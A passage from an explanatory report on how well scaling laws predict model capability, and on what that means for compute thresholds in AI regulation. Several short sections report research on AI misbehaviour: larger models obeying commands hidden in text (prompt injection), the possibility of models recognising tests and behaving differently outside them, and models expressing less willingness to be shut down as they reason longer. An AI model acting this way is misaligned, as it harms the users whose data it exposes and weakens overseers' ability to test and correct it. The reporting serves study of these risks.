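The European threshold is about 12 times the crossing, and the American one about 116 times. Both are above the whole range that Kaplan and colleagues considered plausible for the crossing. Anyone using their straight line to estimate the loss at either threshold would be applying it where Kaplan and colleagues expected it to have broken down.

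Progress continued past the crossing. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 24 times as much compute as the crossing point, and OpenAI's curve with a floor still predicted its loss. The contradiction came largely from the slow growth of training text in Kaplan's recipe, and developers could avoid it by using more text, in line with Hoffmann's results. Kaplan and colleagues had also wondered whether the loss at the crossing, about 1.7, might be the floor for natural language. Besiroglu's estimate of that floor, 1.82, is close, but the two figures are hard to compare because they come from different text, divided into tokens in different ways.

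### How the choice of runs changes the answer

Researchers still have a lot of freedom in fitting these formulas. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that only 19 provided their analysis code. Most of the papers trained only models with fewer than a billion parameters, and a majority did not report any meaningful check of their law. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extrapolated before it becomes inaccurate.

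Li and colleagues then fitted laws to three sets of training runs, varying one choice at a time. Fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave an optimal ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. The researchers' initial guess about the best ratio had in effect decided the result. Training every model at the same learning rate or leaving out the largest models also changed the optimal ratio substantially.

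Replacing a detailed FLOP count with the simple formula 6 × N × D made no visible difference to the fits, so this standard approximation is unlikely to be a major source of error here.

Some mistakes in counting parameters are harmless. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in Hoffmann's paper differ by up to 15.2 percent from those given by a standard formula, but the best ratio was near 20 tokens per parameter with either set. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same number, the exponents barely changed. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model did change the slope of the trend, because a fixed number is a much larger share of a small model than of a large one. Leaving out the embeddings has a similar effect, which helps explain why Kaplan's error mattered so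 much.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that a scaling law extrapolates better when it is fitted to varied runs. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* tested laws fitted to runs that all had the same ratio of tokens to parameters. On models with other ratios, Chinchilla's formula had an average R² of 0.78 and Kaplan's had 0.50. This matters in practice because DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, far from the ratio of 20 that Chinchilla made standard.

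*Skaling* (2026) compares Chinchilla's formula with a new one that combines its exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. When fitted to a full grid of runs, the two had similar errors on the most distant predictions. When fitted to only an L-shaped selection of those runs, Chinchilla's formula had an error about four times larger than with the full grid and six times that of the new formula. A better formula can partly make up for missing data, but someone fitting a law has no sure way of knowing which formula will.

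### Repeated text

Hoffmann never trained a model on the same text twice, so D in the formula means fresh text, which is in limited supply. Hoffmann projected that the best model for 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, a little above the American threshold, would have a trillion parameters and need 21 trillion tokens.

A developer who has only half that much text can train on it twice. This takes the same number of FLOPs, but the loss may differ. If the model learned nothing from the second pass, its loss would be the same as after the first, at half the compute. The second pass probably helps, but less than new text would. To account for this, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, whose work Li and colleagues include in their survey, added terms to Chinchilla's formula that count repeated text for less with each pass.

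Repeating training data can also distort the fitted law. DeepSeek's researchers got an exponent of 0.578 on the OpenWebText2 dataset and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of it. The disagreement is unresolved. A larger concern for compute thresholds is that two models with identical FLOP counts can differ in how much of that compute was used on fresh text.

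### The same FLOP count with different losses

These errors affect where the curves lie more than how they rank models. Under both Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws, loss falls as compute grows if developers keep to one sensible recipe, and none of the corrections reversed that. Compute ranks models less reliably when their recipes differ. Megatron-Turing NLG used almost 50% more compute than Chinchilla, by the 6 × N × D count, yet Chinchilla beat it on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report both scores.

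Suppose a developer had followed Kaplan's law in full at 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The law recommends a model with about 6.5 trillion parameters, trained on only 260 billion tokens. On Besiroglu's constants, that model would have a loss of 1.97, no better than Chinchilla's, though Chinchilla used a seventeenth of the compute and falls far below the threshold. The larger model's actual loss might be even higher, because the five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside, which had very little text for their size, did much worse than the formula predicts.

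## Curves that bend or reverse

In the formulas of Kaplan and Hoffmann, loss always falls as compute grows, but more and more slowly, and pretraining loss has mostly behaved this way. Other measures of performance have suddenly begun to improve faster, or have got worse for a while and then recovered. Researchers use the term "break" for a point where the slope changes. A curve fitted to data from before a break gives misleading predictions after it.

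### A formula that allows for breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for such curves:

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × ∏ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ × fᵢ)

Here x is the quantity the developer increases, such as compute, training data or parameters, and y is the result, such as an error rate. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of its first stretch on logarithmic axes. The symbol ∏ means that the brackets, one for each break, are multiplied together. With no breaks, the formula becomes the one OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss.

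Each break brings three constants of its own:

- dᵢ is the position of the break, for example the amount of compute at which it happens.
- cᵢ is the change in slope from one side of the break to the other.
- fᵢ sets the sharpness. A small value gives a corner, and a large one gives a gradual bend.

When x is far below d, x/d is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is far above d, the 1 is negligible and the bracket is roughly proportional to x^(−c), which adds c to how steeply the curve falls. A negative c flattens the curve or, if it is large enough in magnitude, turns it upward.

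Caballero's team compared this formula with four simpler ones on a published benchmark of 72 image-recognition tasks and 20 language tasks. They fitted each formula to runs with less training data and used it to predict the results of runs with more. The table shows how often each formula gave the most accurate prediction.

| Formula | Best on image tasks | Best on language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | 2.78% | 10% |
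| Power law with a floor | 4.17% | 5% |
| Power law that begins after a flat stretch | 9.72% | 10% |
| Power law between chance performance and a floor | 13.89% | 0% |
| Broken neural scaling law | 69.44% | 75% |

The margin varied widely. In one test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the plain power law missed the error rate by about 13 percent and the broken law by less than 1 percent. In a test on a smaller image collection, the plain power law was again off by about 13 percent, but the broken law was off by about 24 percent. The benchmark also included five language models' losses on unseen text. The ordinary formula with a floor missed these by less than 0.2 percent every time, so adding constants could improve the predictions very little.

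A formula with one break has six constants to estimate, and one with two breaks has nine. With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is no evidence that the formula is right. Caballero and colleagues suggest choosing the number of breaks by holding back the few largest runs and seeing which version predicts them best. This method can find a break only if the runs extend far enough to show it.

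### What runs before a break can reveal

Suppose an error rate has no floor, and its slope is 0.1 before a break and 0.3 after it. Two orders of magnitude past the break, the old fit predicts that the error has fallen to 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, of its value at the break. The error has actually fallen to 10^(−0.6), or 0.25, so the old fit's prediction is too high by a factor of 2.5.

A regulator who used the same curve to estimate how much compute a given performance requires would make a far larger mistake. Suppose the break is at 10^23 FLOP, and a model becomes worrying once its error falls to a quarter of its value at the break. The real curve reaches that level at 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The old fit would put it at 10^29 FLOP, which is 10,000 times too high.

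Early runs give less warning when the break is sharper. With f = 1, a run at a tenth of the compute at which the break occurs would have an error about 2 percent below the old line, and a careful developer might notice. With f = 0.2, a sharper break, the difference at the same point is less than one part in a million, which is much smaller than the variation between repeated training runs.

Caballero and colleagues measured this limit on a small model that learned to add four-digit numbers. They used training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaged more than 1,000 runs at each size. The curve became much steeper at around 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of it only when they included runs with at least 720. When they simulated an unlimited number of runs by using noise-free points from the fitted formula, they still needed points up to about 415. More runs could therefore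 reduce the training-set size needed from 720 to about 415, but would not make the break predictable from smaller sets. They concluded that no current extrapolation method works when a sharp break lies well beyond the data.

The same limit applies to their benchmark results. The data used for fitting generally already included a break, so the high scores show that the formula can continue a curve after a break has appeared, but not that it can predict one. Their definition of a break also covers the sudden improvements that other researchers call emergent abilities.

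A legislature that sets a threshold above every existing model is in much the same position as someone who has only the runs below 415 examples. If the curve only steepens, models trained with more compute will still be more capable, but a given capability will appear at a different amount of compute than the earlier fit predicted. The earlier data would not show that the threshold was in the wrong place.

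### Error that rises and falls again

Some curves change direction. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found that as they made a neural network larger or trained it for longer, its performance could get worse before it got better. Double descent is named for the shape of the curve, in which the error on new examples falls, rises to a peak and falls again.

OpenAI's *Deep double descent* places the peak where a network is only just large enough to fit all its training examples. Polynomials help to explain why. Only one polynomial with ten adjustable constants passes through ten given points, and if the points contain random errors, that curve may have to swing wildly to reach them all. With a hundred constants, many curves pass through the points, and training often settles on a smoother one. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same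 two regimes and traces the effect back to work from 1995. Extra data can also do harm by bringing a model of fixed size closer to the point where it only just fits its examples.

None of the four simpler formulas can describe double descent, because each can only rise or only fall. Caballero and colleagues reproduced one such curve, from translation models, using a formula with two breaks, but the runs they fitted already covered both breaks. Someone with only the runs from the rising part of the curve could reasonably have concluded that larger models were worse.

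Double descent is probably a minor concern for compute thresholds. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, including Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. Stopping training early, a common precaution, also tends to remove it, and a language model that reads most of its text only once has little opportunity to fit that text exactly. The reversals researchers have found in language models mostly involve particular tasks.

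### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means performance on a task gets worse as model size or training compute grows. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. Each entrant submitted at least 300 text-completion questions, an argument for the task's importance and a chart of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting a quirk of GPT-3. The models were trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP.

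A task with wrong answers marked as right would automatically show inverse scaling, so paid workers checked a sample of each winning task. They agreed with 98 to 100 percent of the intended answers. Reviewers also considered how steadily performance fell, how many model families showed the effect, and whether the examples represented the task fairly.

The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second or grand prize, largely because the entries did not demonstrate serious consequences outside the test. The winning tasks show that larger models can do worse on questions people find easy. They are very weak evidence of how common such tasks are, because entrants had searched for them.

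McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- **Strong prior.** Larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. In the Redefine task, the prompt says that π now means 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models more often answered 3.
- **Unwanted imitation.** Training text contains human mistakes, and a model that predicts text better may reproduce them better. In Modus Tollens, larger models rejected a valid logical deduction of a kind that people also get wrong. The correct answer was always "Yes", however, so a slight general leaning towards "No" could turn a near-perfect score into a score near zero.
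- **Distractor task.** An easier task is hidden inside the real one. NeQA asks, for example, which of two things a beagle is *not*. Small models guess, while larger ones recognise that a beagle is a dog and choose "dog". Several model families fell below chance at about 10^22 FLOP.
- **Misleading examples.** In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt gives ten examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. It then describes a bad bet that happened to win and asks whether taking it was the right decision. Larger models were better at picking up the false pattern and judged the bet by its result.

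### Where the prize's trends turned round

Google researchers soon ran the eleven winning tasks on four sizes of the company's PaLM model (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*). The largest had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell and then rose again in a U-shape, and on one it rose throughout.

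The table combines these results with what McKenzie and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

| Task | What the model has to do | Proposed cause | Trend across PaLM sizes | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, including its mistake | Strong prior | U-shaped | No score reported |
| Memo Trap | End a well-known phrase with a different word | Strong prior | U-shaped | Poor |
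| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Strong prior | Inverse | No score reported |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence without obeying a command inside it | Strong prior | Inverse | No score reported |
| Modus Tollens | Judge a simple deduction | Unwanted imitation | U-shaped | Good |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Distractor task | Inverse | Mixed |
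| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Distractor task | U-shaped | No score reported |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Distractor task | U-shaped | No score reported |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds new information | Distractor task | Inverse | Good |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Misleading examples | U-shaped | Good |
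| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples that repeat one answer | Misleading examples | Positive | Good |

Curves called "U-shaped" often showed only a partial recovery. On Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. With only four model sizes, an upturn could also depend heavily on one model's result.

GPT-4's score on Hindsight Neglect was a much clearer reversal. Accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, and then GPT-4 scored 100 percent. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have expected GPT-4 to score lowest. OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict, in the same report that described its accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss. McKenzie and colleagues were unsure whether GPT-4 belongs in the same series as the older models, since OpenAI had disclosed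 little about it. Some of the jump may have come from different data or later training.

The prize had therefore collected curves that later broke, some within about one order of magnitude of the data. Wei and colleagues suggested that distractor tasks were responsible. In their account, small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models can ignore it and do the real task. They did not test this explanation experimentally. Even if it is right, it does not show how to calculate the compute a model needs before its performance recovers.

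The trends also depended on the prompt. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example, all four of PaLM's remaining inverse trends became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, performance rose with size on four tasks, and models of every size were almost perfect on Modus Tollens. The models' training compute was the same in each case, so two researchers using different prompts could have reached opposite conclusions about whether models with more compute performed better on a task.

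Trends can also reverse for the worse. On Prompt Injection, models improved until about 10^21 FLOP and then deteriorated, a pattern that McKenzie and colleagues call inverted-U scaling. They also tested Anthropic models at 15 points during training, and the largest model's performance on Resisting Correction changed direction more than once in a single run.

### Reversals that concern safety

Most of the prize's tasks are weak evidence against ranking models by compute. A larger model that misreads "not" is less capable in one narrow respect, but the same models were improving on broad tests such as MMLU. A compute threshold can work despite many exceptions of this kind, especially when people have searched for them.

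Prompt Injection is more serious because it is a security problem. A company might give a model access to private medical records and then have it read a stranger's email. If the email contains a command to send the records elsewhere, the model should ignore it. In the contest, models had to copy text that contained a hidden command. Small models could not do this, slightly larger ones copied the text correctly, and the largest could follow instructions well enough that they started obeying the command.

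Performance on the safety test fell here because a general ability had improved. Capability and risk both rose with compute, which is the assumption behind compute thresholds. Inverse scaling in safe behaviour can therefore support the case for a threshold, even though inverse scaling in ability weakens it.

McKenzie and colleagues gathered several earlier findings, including that larger models were more likely to repeat popular misconceptions, showed more social bias when a question was ambiguous, and memorised more of their training text, which can include personal information. Another was that the largest GPT-3 models produced the most toxic text. A developer who took falling pretraining loss as a sign of improvement on these harms would have been wrong.

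But training after pretraining can change the direction of these trends. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers people prefer, reversed the trend for popular misconceptions. On Resisting Correction, Anthropic's RLHF models showed stronger inverse scaling than its models without it, and on Prompt Injection, models with extra instruction training had some of the worst results. McKenzie and colleagues left this later training out of their FLOP counts because it used only a small fraction of the total. So two models with almost the same FLOP count could differ considerably in how safely they behaved.

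They also raised the possibility of a more dangerous inverted U. A model that becomes able to recognise tests could behave well during them and differently elsewhere. Its safety scores would keep improving with compute while its behaviour in use got worse. They knew of no such case in 2023, but a curve fitted to test scores alone could not reveal one.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which uses inference compute and usually improves performance. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which it worsens performance. They tested nine models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1. Much stronger models have since overtaken all nine.

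The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the "controlled" experiments, they asked models for different amounts of reasoning, from none up to 16,384 tokens for some models. In the "natural" experiments, they let each model answer every question five times and compared its shorter attempts with its longer ones.

The simplest task was to count two objects, such as an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant mathematics or code. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent without reasoning to between 85 and 90 percent with long reasoning when the distraction was mathematics, and to about 80 percent when it was code. When the prompt contained five mathematical distractions and reasoning length was not controlled, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 percent on its shortest attempts to 30 percent on its longest. OpenAI's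 o3 was more stable, and its accuracy rose with longer reasoning in the experiments that used code and controlled reasoning length.

A second version disguised easy questions as famous paradoxes. One described the chance that two people in a room share a birthday and asked how many rooms there were. Models often began working through the paradox's usual solution. On these questions, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

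In another task, models used real data on 500 students to predict each student's grade from factors such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time correlated most strongly with grades (0.73), but Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Showing the model examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

The researchers also used 200 logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements. In the natural experiments, Opus 4, o3 and R1 all did worse on their longer attempts, which often contained repeated second-guessing. Results in the controlled experiments were mixed. Opus 4 improved with moderate reasoning, declined with more, and recovered when it reasoned for longer still.

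The natural experiments are harder to interpret because a long attempt may be the result of a mistake as well as its cause. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers are more accurate on average, likely because they tend to come from attempts that start on the right path, while attempts that start badly go on longer as the model tries to recover. It also reports that accuracy first rises with reasoning length and then falls as the output becomes repetitive. The declines in the controlled experiments are therefore better evidence that extra reasoning itself can do harm.

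These failures were largely separate from the ones in the prize, since Gema and colleagues found little inverse scaling with longer reasoning on the prize's tasks. Models also kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. How performance changes with training compute may therefore be a poor guide to how it changes with inference compute, which existing thresholds do not count. But more inference compute can also help greatly, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) cites studies in which small models given enough of it outperformed much larger ones.

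Gema and colleagues also ran 15 safety tests. The clearest result came from questions about whether a model would accept being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that expressed willingness fell from 60 to 47 percent. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 percent, and for R1 it stayed at about 71 or 72 percent.

This result is weak evidence of a general danger. The researchers chose to focus on the shutdown questions because those showed a clear trend, while most of the other safety tests gave flat or noisy results. The questions also measured what a model wrote about being shut down, not whether it would resist. In its longer answers, Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real. The result still gives evaluators a reason to test models at several reasoning lengths, since a model whose short answers look safe may answer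 differently when it reasons for longer.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests another way to read the Sonnet 4 result. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from making the same mistake consistently, and variance is the part that comes from giving different answers on different attempts. They generally asked each question at least 30 times and calculated the share of the error due to variance, which they call error-incoherence:

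error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The score measures how inconsistent a model's errors are, from 0 for a model that always chooses the same wrong answer to 1 for one whose errors are entirely inconsistent. In tests of science questions, programming and safety, the score rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still clearly more inconsistent, though about as accurate.

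Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time it was asked one question about being disconnected. The fall from 60 to 47 percent in the earlier study could therefore partly reflect more random answers rather than a stronger tendency towards self-preservation. Evaluators would need to ask the same questions repeatedly to distinguish the two.

Hägele and colleagues also compared sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers expect inconsistent failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Models could therefore become more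 capable while their failures become rarer but harder to anticipate from a few tests.

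## Predicting task scores from loss

A developer can submit forecasts of its model's benchmark scores to persuade the European Commission that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. A forecast of loss would not be enough, because nobody can tell from a loss of 1.9 whether a model can solve an equation or break into a server. Developers therefore often predict loss from compute, then predict the score from the loss. The second prediction is much less reliable than the first.

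### The two-step method

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used the method to predict the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text as the large models. The ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two large models.

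For the first step, they used a task loss in place of the ordinary pretraining loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. They fitted Chinchilla's formula to it, with its terms for model size and training data. For the second step, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k × (L − L₀))) + b

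L is the task loss, and L₀ is the loss at the middle of the S. The constant b is the score of a model that is only guessing, a is the distance from b to the top of the curve, and k sets the steepness (it is negative because accuracy falls as loss rises). The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a small improvement in loss hardly changes the score of a high-loss model that is still guessing. In the middle, the same improvement can add many points.

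The predictions were within 2 percentage points for both large models on four of the eight tasks, including MMLU, and the average error over all eight was about 4 points. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped the middle step and predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was more than 30 points. They were extrapolating to a 13-billion-parameter model that used about 200 times as much compute as the largest model on the ladder.

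They also found that the tasks on which a small model's loss fluctuated most near the end of training tended to have the largest forecast errors, so a developer can spot some of the unreliable forecasts in advance. Fits that used only a FLOP count were worse on every task than fits that used model size and data separately. A compute threshold is based only on the FLOP count, which can be the same for a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time.

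Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, tried to predict an average over many tasks. They trained 104 models on three collections of web text and other material (C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb), and fitted this curve for the second step:

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × L)

The constants ε, k and γ are fitted to the data. The table shows how far the predictions for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, missed the true error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

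| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | OpenBookQA (science questions) | ARC-Easy (science questions) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 16.8% | 29.0% | 15.0% | 79.6% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 8.4% | 5.2% | 14.4% | 25.7% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 1.9% | 26.1% | 16.6% | 82.0% |

The predicted averages were very accurate even though predictions for some individual tasks were badly wrong, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. But when Gadre and colleagues left out the largest model used for the second fit, which had 1.4 billion parameters, the error on the RedPajama average rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent.

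An accurate average suits a law like the EU's, which depends on whether a model is among the most advanced overall. It is much less helpful for a rule about one dangerous ability, such as finding security holes in software, which is closer to a single task.

### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Gadre and colleagues had run 46 tasks in all. They built their average from the 17 on which at least one very small model had scored 10 points or more above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to all 46 and plotted each score against loss. They found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39 percent. The other 28 failed in five ways:

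- Inverse: the score got worse as loss improved.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changed direction, as in the U-shaped curves of the Inverse Scaling Prize.
- Noisy: the score improved overall, but the points were widely scattered.
- Trendless: the score had no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stayed flat and then rose steeply.

The 39 percent figure doesn't measure the share of all tasks that are predictable, because the models were small and some of the trendless tasks may have been too hard for any of them. Lourie and colleagues also counted a task as predictable only if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Breakthrough tasks fail that test, although a sigmoid can fit their scores well once some models have reached the steep part of the curve. But a forecaster has only the smaller models' scores, and if those are all on the flat part, the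 sigmoid could start to rise almost anywhere.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. To compare models trained on different collections, developers have to measure loss on a common text, and there is no agreed choice. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, using CoQA, a task made up of questions in a conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models scored better at a given loss. When they kept the same models and answers but measured loss on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored better at a given loss.

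Changing the experimental setup could also alter the shape of a curve. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that used some of the same training text and tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Gadre's scores changed direction while the second project's followed a clean curve. The two projects differed in model design, question wording and the number of answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project's results showed no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one.

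The link between loss and task scores is much tighter under controlled conditions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed equally well on various tasks when the training text, tokenization and model design were fixed. A single developer can keep these fixed, but they vary between developers, so two companies' models with the same loss may have quite different abilities.

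### The forecast for MATH

One forecast from 2021 was far off. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model tested got 6.9 percent right. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent.

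Accuracy rose very slowly with model size. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4 percent, and one with 15 times as many scored 6.9 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in parameters would keep adding the same number of points, and estimated that a model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40 percent.

The published scores are enough to roughly reconstruct the estimate. The models differed in size by a factor of 15, or about 1.18 orders of magnitude, so the 1.5-point gain works out to about 1.27 points per order of magnitude. Getting from 6.9 to 40 percent takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 orders of magnitude at that rate. Multiplying 1.5 billion parameters by 10^26 gives about 10^35. The estimate therefore takes a trend seen over a 15-fold range of model sizes and extends it by a factor of 10^26.

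Google researchers passed 40 percent on MATH the next year. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained three sizes of PaLM further on mathematical text and called the resulting models Minerva. The table shows the models' MATH scores.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
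| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Increasing model size alone raised scores only a little. The largest PaLM had 360 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2 in the 2021 study, but it scored only 8.8 percent. A straight line through the two larger PaLM models would still have reached 40 percent only at about 10^18 parameters, which is absurdly large, though 17 orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate.

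The biggest change was the training text. Lewkowycz and colleagues collected 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages containing mathematics, preserving the formulas, which ordinary cleaning of web text often destroys. The extra training nearly quadrupled the largest model's score and took about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6 × N × D count, or roughly 3 percent of the compute already used to train PaLM.

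Minerva also wrote out its working before giving an answer. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried this in 2021 and found that it lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, probably because an error in one step led to errors in the rest. For the last column of the table, Lewkowycz and colleagues had the largest model write 64 solutions to each problem, and the smaller ones 256, and took the most common final answer. This works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the answer that recurs most is more likely to be right. Choosing answers this way added about 17 points to the largest model's score and required more inference compute but no extra training.

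The 540-billion-parameter and 62-billion-parameter models both passed 40 percent, but only with voting. Training the smaller model took about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP in total, a thirtieth of the European threshold. The 2021 estimate of the number of parameters needed was too high by a factor of more than 10^24.

Hendrycks and colleagues had stated their assumption and presented the figure as a reason to look for better methods, which were later found. Their results also suggested that model size was the wrong variable to extrapolate, because training on a special collection of mathematics exercises had helped the smallest GPT-2 about as much as making a model 130 times larger. But a regulator who had used the trend to estimate how much compute would produce a competent mathematician would have concluded that no computer on Earth could provide enough.

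### Emergent abilities

MATH scores rose slowly and then quickly as methods changed, but other scores jumped when developers only made models larger. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and concluded that extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict such abilities.

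One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then well above zero at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10^23 FLOP. A second example was Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but PaLM, which had the same general design, beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

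*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Many tests gave credit only for a perfect answer, so a model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right scored zero, the same as a model that got none right. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers gave partial credit, larger models got steadily more digits right and the jump disappeared.

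The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and a mistake on one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting everything right is p multiplied by itself n times:

success = p^n

| Accuracy on each step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 20-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 44% | 4% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% |
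| 0.95 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% |

As accuracy on each step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the 20-step task rises from about 1 percent to 36 percent. A researcher who measured only finished tasks would see almost nothing and then a sudden ability, even though accuracy on each step had improved modestly and steadily.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured loss on six BIG-bench tasks and found that it was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they considered the explanation incomplete, because abilities also emerged on tasks where the model only chooses between given answers, so the scoring could not have hidden partly correct answers. They also couldn't tell from the improving loss when the score would rise. Du and colleagues later found that some abilities appeared only once pretraining loss had fallen below a certain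 level, even with continuous metrics.

The format of a test can also produce a jump. Bhagia and colleagues scored their multiple-choice questions by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability, and this method showed progress at every model size. If they had shown the model all the options and asked for a letter, they would have seen no ability in models with fewer than several billion parameters. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo are therefore probably right about many of the jumps, but not all.

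### Why partial credit doesn't help a regulator

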